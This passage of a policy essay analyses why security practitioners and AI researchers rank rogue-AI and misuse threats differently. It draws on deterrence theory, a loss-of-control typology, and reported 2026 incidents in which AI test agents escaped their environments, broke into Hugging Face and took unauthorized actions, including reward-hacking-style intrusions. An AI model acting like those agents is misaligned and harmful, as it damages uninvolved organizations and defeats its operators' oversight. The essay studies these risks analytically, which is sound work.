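Calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people goes too far. Suppose an agency has 1,000 analysts, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of leaking files in a given year. The agency should expect about one leak a year. Now replace the analysts with 1,000 copies of one model, and suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance in a given year that a flaw makes all of them leak. The average is still one leak a year, but the agency would have no leaks in almost every year and 1,000 in a rare one. A long record of good behavior would therefore be much weaker evidence about the copies than about the analysts.

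Other differences favor the agency. It can test a model with the same temptation thousands of times, read a full log of its actions and remove its access in seconds, none of which it can do with an employee. But background checks, questions about debts and the fear of prison have no obvious equivalent for a model. So the insider framework is more useful for deciding who monitors an AI system and who can suspend it than for predicting which system will cause trouble.

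### Three threats in one strategy

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) try to combine the two threat models at the level of states. They list three threats to national security: rival states, rogue actors such as terrorists, and uncontrolled AI systems. They also describe three ways people could lose control of AI.

- *By structure.* Companies and armed forces rely on AI for more and more decisions, because anyone who refuses falls behind. Eventually they can't switch it off without ruining themselves.
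- *By intent.* Somebody releases a capable AI agent with no safeguards and tells it to survive and spread.
- *By accident.* AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster than people can follow. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year.

Only the third is close to the usual research model. The first needs neither an enemy nor a misaligned system, and some of the security practitioners in the survey described loss of control in much the same way. The second begins with misuse and becomes a loss of control once the person who released the agent can't call it back. The July break-in doesn't fit any of the three well because it was an accident in an ordinary test and involved no runaway research. A strategy for superintelligence could easily leave out events on that scale, though governments are far more likely to face them first.

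The proposed remedy comes from nuclear strategy. If one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project, from hacking a training run to bombing a data center. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. Rivals have a reason to sabotage the project whether they expect it to succeed or to escape its owners' control, so the same threat applies to both dangers.

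Threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects makes the problem of an uncontrolled AI easier to handle because it puts the pressure on leaders, who can fear sabotage even if an AI can't. But the threat works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time and agree on what makes it dangerous. A mistaken strike on a data center could also start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also compare attitudes to risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most about a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. In a race to build superintelligence, officials who regard defeat as unacceptable might tolerate a risk of 10 percent or more, over 30,000 times higher. Players in Intelligence Rising similarly kept deploying untested systems because a rival might win.

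#### The view from Beijing

Official Chinese writing also combines the two threat models. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warns that leading AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

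Like the research threat model, the warning places the danger in the AI system. In the same month as the essay, China's economic planning agency promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Such standards could cover training, where researchers think the danger begins.

The party journal essay is decent evidence that Chinese officials can discuss rogue AI without departing from the party's position. That would matter in a crisis like Robot Insurgency, where an American president might have to persuade Beijing that no human was behind an attack. But the essay is not a policy, and Beijing may have diplomatic reasons to present itself as responsible about AI.

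### An opponent that doesn't fear punishment

The security model has the most trouble with a rogue AI when it comes to deterrence. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls rogue AI a blind spot in security doctrine. A government can deter an opponent only if it notices the threat, weighs the consequences and changes its behavior. Generous, Cook and Pruet doubt that a powerful AI outside human control would do this, especially once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power.

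In the simplest version of deterrence theory, an attack is worthwhile for the attacker if

$$sG > pL,$$

where $s$ is the chance that the attack succeeds, $G$ is the gain, $p$ is the chance of punishment and $L$ is how much the punishment hurts. Governments usually try to raise $p$ and $L$. If an AI doesn't mind anything that a government can do to it, $L$ is zero, and even a small chance of success makes the attack worthwhile. Sanctions and prison sentences then achieve nothing.

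It is less clear that $L$ would be zero. Generous and his co-authors imagine an AI that tries to preserve itself, while The Strategist argues that the danger in war is that AI doesn't care about self-preservation. The difference matters because an AI that seeks to survive, even if only to finish its task, has something to lose. A credible threat of shutdown might restrain it, or might push it into the kind of risk-taking that Gruetzemacher warned about.

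Defenders can still lower $s$, the chance of success, by isolating important systems or installing physical shutoffs. Strategists call this deterrence by denial when it persuades an opponent not to try. These measures don't have to persuade an AI, because they can stop it even if it doesn't fear punishment. The argument from Los Alamos is therefore a strong objection to relying on threats of retaliation, but a much weaker objection to relying on good defenses.

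Generous and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion. They recommend monitoring for rogue AI, including experiments on a computer with no outside connection, and they want trained teams and equipment in place before an AI escapes. They also want more secrecy, because developers train AI on public text that explains how people plan to detect and counter malicious AI. But that secrecy would also keep outside researchers from finding mistakes in the defenses.

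### The dispute over the word "rogue"

After the July break-in, several experts objected to the headlines about rogue AI. Alan Woodward, a computer security professor, told Scientific American that the agent hadn't really run amok. Oli Buckley, another cybersecurity professor, told Live Science that the models had not developed an agenda of their own. Buckley argued that people had rewarded the models for reaching an objective, relaxed some of the usual controls and underestimated how good the models would be at finding an unexpected route.

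Deven Desai, a professor of law and ethics, argues in Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026) that calling an agent rogue suggests its makers couldn't have done much about it. But if a company doesn't specify what its software may do, it shouldn't be surprised when the software tries everything that might achieve its goal. Computer scientists have known about this problem for decades.

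In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom accepts nearly all of Buckley's facts but finds the conclusion misleading. The models kept the goal OpenAI had given them, but so does the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and destroys the world to make more of them. If that machine also "didn't go rogue," the phrase is not reassuring. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference, so an AI can be dangerous without inventing a sinister goal of its own.

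Haggstrom's view of the danger is compatible with Desai's view of responsibility, and both are right. The gym booking shows that a company can't list every harmful route in advance, so writing better instructions may not prevent them all. The company still decides whether to give an agent tools and internet access, and this limitation makes that decision more serious.

Archer and Suhendra (2026) raise a more philosophical objection in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*. They think a truly general intelligence would stop and question its plan if its literal instructions became absurd. They therefore see a contradiction in the rogue AI that people fear, which is intelligent enough to defeat humanity but unable to notice the absurdity. To Archer and Suhendra, the recent incidents show the limits of AI's generality.

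Even if that definition of general intelligence is right, it follows only that a rogue AI wouldn't be fully general. It could still be very good at breaking into computers. People can also recognize that a plan is harmful and continue anyway. One of Anthropic's models worked out that its target was real and continued, while another stopped, so noticing the problem did not by itself determine what a model did next.

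Much of the remaining dispute is about definitions. Buckley uses "rogue" for a machine that adopts its own agenda, which excludes the July agents. Officials in the exercises use it for a system that acts against its operators' wishes with no human directing it. That definition includes the July agents, because OpenAI wanted a test result but didn't want them to attack Hugging Face to get it. Because "rogue" doesn't specify what an AI was trying to do or who gave it access, an official who hears that one has "gone rogue" should ask about both.

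## Organizational habits that could explain the difference

Security practitioners and misalignment researchers may differ in what they suspect first because their organizations' routines make some dangers easy to notice and others easy to miss. But a habit explains the difference only if it changes what people notice and people without the habit notice something else. Very little of the evidence shows both.

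### Theories of routines and accidents

Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968) makes the best-known case that routines shape what governments do. One of its three models treats a government's action as the output of large organizations following standard procedures, rather than as one leader's rational choice. Each organization handles a narrow set of problems, gathers information about them, promotes people who are good at them, and prepares for a few standard scenarios. The US Tactical Air Command, for example, designed planes and trained pilots to fight enemy aircraft, although supporting ground troops in Vietnam was a more likely job. On this view, the best guide to what an organization will do tomorrow is what it does today, and large changes mostly follow disasters. An agency that exists to catch spies would therefore treat a misbehaving AI agent as a spying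 case until that approach failed badly.

Other scholars doubt that the model is sound. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of all three of Allison's models and concluded that each needs substantial reformulation. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book doesn't explain the missile crisis. Allison's work is a good reason to look for organizational habits, but it doesn't prove that they matter.

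The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* explains that the theory applies to systems that are both complex, so small failures can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided, any one of which operators could easily have handled, and three of which had happened before. The theory predicts that a serious AI accident could happen without an enemy or a badly trained model, and that investigators would probably blame the operators anyway.

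*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that Perrow's theory helps with a particular AI system only if somebody works out the relevant interactions. The theory only partly fits the July break-in at Hugging Face. Capable models, relaxed safeguards and a way out of the test environment combined to produce something OpenAI hadn't expected. But the attack unfolded over days and Hugging Face's staff stopped it, so the coupling was fairly loose. The internet connection that Anthropic and its partner left open looks more like an ordinary, preventable mistake.

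The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's ideas against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces. He found that groups inside those organizations often had interests that kept the organizations from learning. He also considered a more hopeful theory. *High reliability organizations* (2019) uses his words to describe its claim that well-designed organizations can make up for human weaknesses and act more rationally than individuals. Sagan concluded that the nuclear record fitted Perrow's ideas better. Applied to AI, his work predicts that agencies and companies will learn least from the near misses that embarrass them.

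Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both theories, partly for confusing reliability with safety. The distinction matters for AI because an agent that finishes every task by breaking into someone's computer is reliable but unsafe.

### What practitioners say about their own institutions

The Institute for Security and Technology's survey asked practitioners to name the most significant gap in their community's understanding of AI. Many described slow adaptation, missing expertise and a lack of independent testing. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others said colleagues were only now starting conversations that specialists had held years before.

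The question assumed a gap existed, so it invited criticism. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also reported few counts and used language models to help find themes in the answers, though staff then checked the themes. But a separate multiple-choice question about gaps in defending against AI threats produced similar results. On that question, 59 percent of respondents chose speed of response, 48 percent chose legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38 percent chose coordination between government and companies.

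Slowness alone can't explain why practitioners put misuse first, because a slow organization should be behind on every new danger. Slowness could contribute if misalignment reached these organizations later than misuse did. That is plausible, but the survey didn't cover it.

### Duties that depend on the attacker

Governments divide security work largely by who did the harm. Police investigate criminals, armed forces and diplomats deal with states, counterintelligence officers look for spies, and engineers repair malfunctions. Each group has legal powers for its own part of the work. An official with an ambiguous report has a reason to ask who caused the incident before asking what happened, because the answer determines which group handles it.

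*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates the two fields by intent: safety covers accidental behavior, and security covers deliberate attacks by people. An AI system that attacks without human direction doesn't fit this division. By that rule, the July event was an accident for OpenAI and an intrusion for Hugging Face, so the two companies could reasonably have sent it to different departments.

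Divided duties can cause people to miss a threat. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes such a failure before Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. A counterterrorism task force in San Diego had obtained his emails to a foreign terrorist, but the Washington office had jurisdiction. Each office thought the other was monitoring later messages, and neither was. The duties were divided by geography and the suspect was human, so the case shows only that this kind of failure can happen.

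The evidence about AI is thinner. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted rules of engagement for a rogue AI, and survey respondents said no framework exists for acting on a warning sign. But missing rules might delay a response without affecting what officials believe. The players took the rogue AI seriously even though no department had been assigned to deal with one.

Britain is a counterexample. In 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and refocused it on national security and crime, according to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026). A year later, the institute's security team caught the institute's test agents taking unauthorized actions. Despite the new name and mandate, staff evidently still noticed misbehavior that involved no human attacker.

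### Planning against a named enemy

Defense planners need an opponent to plan against, because they can't choose weapons, bases or training for every possible danger. Planning this way may lead them, over time, to treat strange events as the enemy's work. In its report on Robot Insurgency, RAND titled the first key issue with two questions: who did this, and was China involved?

Bunn and Sagan list excessive focus on external threats among the common causes of insider disasters. In 1984, after a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, officials reorganized Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's security to stop an attack from outside, but two of her guards killed her. Organizations that screen their staff carefully are especially likely to assume that none of them are traitors. They might make the same assumption about an AI model approved for a classified network, though nobody has shown that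 they do.

Daily experience could strengthen the habit, because an officer who worried only about outsiders would seem to be right on almost every day. Sagan describes insider threats as improbable on any given day but probable over time, according to Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*. If the chance of an incident were one in 1,000 each day, the chance of at least one would be about 31 percent over a year and 84 percent over five years.

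The best evidence against this explanation comes from nuclear weapons. Respondents in the survey's nuclear section most feared accidental use after an AI error, a misreading or false data. Their field has perhaps the most clearly named adversaries of any, yet they still worry about their own side's machines. One possible reason is that nuclear organizations have a long record of near misses, which Sagan and others have studied. If so, people who plan against an enemy can also watch for accidents, provided they have past near misses to learn from.

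### Buying AI as a tool

One survey respondent complained that officials frame AI as "a tool to acquire" rather than as a change in the strategic environment. A purchasing office specifies what a product must do, tests whether it does it and pays the supplier. Buying AI this way could matter a great deal for misalignment, because a performance test may reward the behavior researchers fear.

Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 trial tasks. The first finishes 950 and stays within its permissions. The second finishes 980, but in 60 of them it uses a password it found in somebody's files. A buyer who measures only completed tasks will choose the second agent. The buyer will learn about the passwords only if the test also records how each agent worked.

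The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, favors speed, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." That sentence is poor evidence that purchasing habits hide misalignment from officials, because whoever wrote it knew about the problem and weighed it against another risk. Researchers may think the writer set the wrong priorities.

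Roughly a quarter of practitioners' survey answers about what holds back military AI blamed slow, outdated procurement, and one respondent wrote that tolerance for a failed program is "almost zero." An organization can be both too slow and too hasty if its managers fear a canceled program more than a misbehaving product. The survey doesn't show whether this is happening, so it would be worth checking in procurement records.

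Respondents in these institutions were also more cautious than the strategy. Only 10 percent wanted to prioritize AI that is both highly autonomous and general-purpose, while 28 percent chose narrow-purpose autonomous systems.

### Learning about models from their sellers

Dependence on vendors is probably the best-documented habit on the security side. Survey respondents said the government had no independent way to evaluate models and little ability to tell marketing from technical fact. European officials had the same difficulty in the FlowGPT exercises, and they also found that their agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, write in the survey report's foreword that the Pentagon's early AI programs spent years trying to close the testing gap.

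An agency without its own tests sees mainly what the developer has measured and chosen to share. If the developer hasn't looked for a behavior, neither knows about it. Anthropic, for instance, discovered its models' break-ins months later, when it searched old records. A developer that wants a contract may also have reason to play down what it finds.

But vendors don't always play down loss of control. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Officials who relied entirely on the industry could end up more worried about loss of control than the evidence justifies. So although dependence on vendors explains why officials are unsure how models behave, it doesn't explain why they would prioritize misuse.

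### Familiar scripts and who pays for them

An organizer with two hours and a dozen busy officials needs a plot they can grasp quickly, and Lawson argues that the plots have been much the same for thirty years. In them, a catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterward unless fear of the scenario persuades it to act sooner. He traces the "day after" label to a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. In a RAND cyber exercise published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbors and the United States during a crisis in the Middle East. By October 2026 Iran and the United States were at war, and Lawson judged cyberattacks the least effective of Iran's responses so far.

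Lawson calls such scenarios useful fiction, because their sponsors use them to tell a story to a particular audience. When AI companies rehearse a catastrophe, that audience is Congress. He doesn't dismiss all planning, and he acknowledges that political scientists have been making wargames more systematic.

His history fits Robot Insurgency rather well. The exercise also begins with a massive cyberattack on infrastructure, and some players worried about panic. RAND made the culprit a rogue AI, a small adaptation of the kind Allison's model would predict. The familiar plot could explain why the exercise opened with a spectacular attack, whereas several of the real break-ins of 2026 went unnoticed for months, but it can't explain why security people would overlook rogue AI, since RAND included one.

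Lawson's example of Iran is weaker evidence than it seems. The 1996 scenario wasn't a forecast, and the absence of a disaster can be partly luck. *Accidents, Normal* reports that after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, US officials counted 17 releases in the US over 20 years that had the same potential. None became another Bhopal, because the other necessary conditions were missing. If each release had had an independent 16 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe, the chance that none would was still about 5 percent. Thirty years without a cyber-catastrophe should lower people's estimates of the risk, but it doesn't make preparing for one foolish.

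#### Roles around the table

The roles in RAND's exercises probably affect which explanations players consider. A player acting as Treasury secretary in one of them will naturally raise financial problems, even if they aren't the most urgent ones. Nobody has the job of arguing that the attacker might be a faulty product from a friendly company. RAND could check for this effect by adding an official responsible for testing AI models to half of the runs.

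#### The donors

Smith and colleagues state that RAND initiated the Robot Insurgency research itself and paid for it with gifts and income from operations. The donors who made or recommended philanthropic gifts include Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse. The report adds that donors do not influence RAND's findings or recommendations.

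Even if that is right, donors who already worry about catastrophic AI may prefer to support a center that studies it, which would lead to more rogue-AI scenarios. This preference can't explain why practitioners fear misuse most, because it would draw attention to rogue AI instead. Private donors also aren't the only ones interested in the subject, since the office that supports Canada's prime minister co-hosted the Ottawa workshop.

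### The researchers' habits

AI researchers also have routines, such as studying the model apart from the organization that runs it. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), lists four kinds of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks arise from incentives, culture and the interaction of many agents, with no single agent at fault. The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Studying the model alone has a practical appeal, because a researcher can run a model thousands of times under slightly different conditions but can't do that with a company.

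*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI researchers have neglected lessons from earlier disasters about designing hazards out of a system. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies an idea from studies of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster: when people repeatedly break a safety rule and nothing terrible happens, the violation comes to seem normal. Dividing work among teams can also keep safety information from the people who need it, even if nobody hides anything. Applying this to the 2026 incidents would mean asking why the model used the internet connection and also asking who was responsible for checking it.

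However, concentrating on models is partly a sensible division of labor, since researchers can study models without denying that organizations matter. Anthropic also first treated its incidents as mainly an operational failure and later added alignment problems to its explanation, so its researchers clearly could see the organizational side. Researchers' choice of topics is documented, but it is only an inference that this choice makes them overlook organizational problems.

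Worst-case reasoning could also explain the difference. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who approached advanced AI as a danger to humanity's existence. Bostrom argued that alignment research had to begin in advance because the outcomes could be extremely good or bad. In a simple calculation of expected harm, an outcome that is 10,000 times as bad but 10,000 times less likely deserves equal attention. Someone who reasons this way can prioritize misalignment while expecting misuse to be far more common.

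Security planners also reason from worst cases, though, and nuclear strategy is mostly worst-case reasoning. So the habit can't explain the difference between the two groups unless they choose different worst cases, and then we would need to explain why they choose differently. The field's practical research agenda was also much more ordinary. It included side effects, keeping AI oversight workable as systems grow, and "reward hacking," in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Researchers can study reward hacking without believing that AI could cause human extinction, and the July break-in was arguably an example of it.

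Selection may matter more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 percent of computer scientists consider misalignment the greatest danger from AI, and that they are 20 times as likely as their colleagues to join a safety team. Just over half the team would then hold that view before learning anything from the work. Colleagues who agree may also make each other more confident. Beliefs about AI and worries about it did go together in the London survey, where researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry.

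Because of this selection, agreement within a safety team is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who joined for other reasons. The team may still be right, since someone who understands a danger early has a good reason to work on it. The same is true of intelligence agencies, which attract people who want to stop foreign enemies.

### Explanations that need no special habit

The simplest rival explanation is that practitioners have learned from experience. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) notes that users already misuse AI models often and finds no compelling reason to expect that anyone can effectively prevent this. An investigator who has seen 1,000 intrusions, all directed by people, would reasonably expect a person to be behind the next one. When the practitioner survey closed, the public knew of no verified case of an AI attacking an uninvolved organization on its own.

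Hugging Face's mistake supports this explanation. The company understands AI models very well, but it still suspected that a person was using the agents that attacked it. The record of past attacks can explain that guess. Habits peculiar to government can't, because Hugging Face isn't an intelligence agency and has no duty to plan against China.

Budgets provide another explanation, which overlaps with the organizational one. Allison describes the Air Force's outburst when its share of defense spending fell, even though the budget gave it about 4 percent more money. An agency that receives money to counter China has a reason to describe AI as a Chinese threat. Researchers have a similar reason to stress misalignment if donors pay for work on it. These incentives surely exist, but the survey had no questions about them. Their effects should change fairly quickly when the money moves, whereas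 routines would change slowly.

Some of the difference may come from who answered the survey. Of the respondents with government experience, 47 percent had served in the Defense Department and 36 percent in the State Department, but only 6 percent in the FBI. Over half of all respondents named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise. The results therefore provide little evidence about criminal investigators, and the habits of policy specialists may not be typical of "security practitioners."

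The difference may also be shrinking. *The Conscience Fallacy* argues that AI companies' safety frameworks already work much like security, because they enforce limits the developer has written without showing that the whole deployed system is acceptably safe. Members of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing after July, and some security analysts now want agencies to monitor AI models as they monitor employees. But a briefing takes little effort. A better sign would be an agency changing who receives reports about misbehaving models, or what suppliers have to test before a sale.

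### How to tell the explanations apart

Several of these habits are documented. Governments depend on vendors and lack independent tests, agencies divide their duties, RAND has used the same exercise format for three decades, and a leading laboratory's safety plan concentrates on models. But the link between any of these habits and how a person ranks threats is still an inference, because nobody has measured both in the same people.

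The survey closed just before OpenAI's disclosure, so the institute could run an inexpensive test by asking the same 111 people again and including an option for AI systems that act against their operators.

| Explanation | Expected answers in a second survey | Expected effect of moving to another kind of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational routines | Little change until agencies change their procedures | First suspicions gradually come to fit the new job |
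| The record of past cases | More concern about rogue AI soon after the incidents | Little change |
| Budgets | A change once money for a new threat arrives | Answers follow the new agency's funding |
| A skewed sample | Little change, but a random sample gives a different ranking | No clear prediction |

If the first survey did not include that option, the institute could compare answers to the old questions directly but would need people's recollections for the new one. Everyone has also seen the same headlines since July, so a rise in concern might reflect publicity more than careful learning.

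A controlled experiment would be better. Organizers could recruit security staff and AI researchers and give them all the same puzzling log, such as the one showing 40 copied personnel files. They would randomly assign half of each group to act as a counterintelligence office and the other half to act as a model-testing office. They would record the first explanation each person investigated and whether that person kept looking after ruling it out.

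If 80 percent of one group and 50 percent of another looked for an intruder first, about 40 people in each of the four groups would usually be enough to detect the difference. That makes 160 people, roughly three times as many as played Robot Insurgency. Each person would have to work alone to count as a separate observation.

If people's first suspicions depended mainly on the office they were assigned, that office's duties would be a good explanation. If security staff looked for an intruder whichever office they were assigned, the cause would be something they brought with them, such as training or experience of past cases. An afternoon in an assigned role influences people much less than twenty years in an agency, so a small effect of the role wouldn't rule out organizational habits. The organizers could partly address this by including officials who had recently moved between agencies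 and comparing them with colleagues who had stayed.
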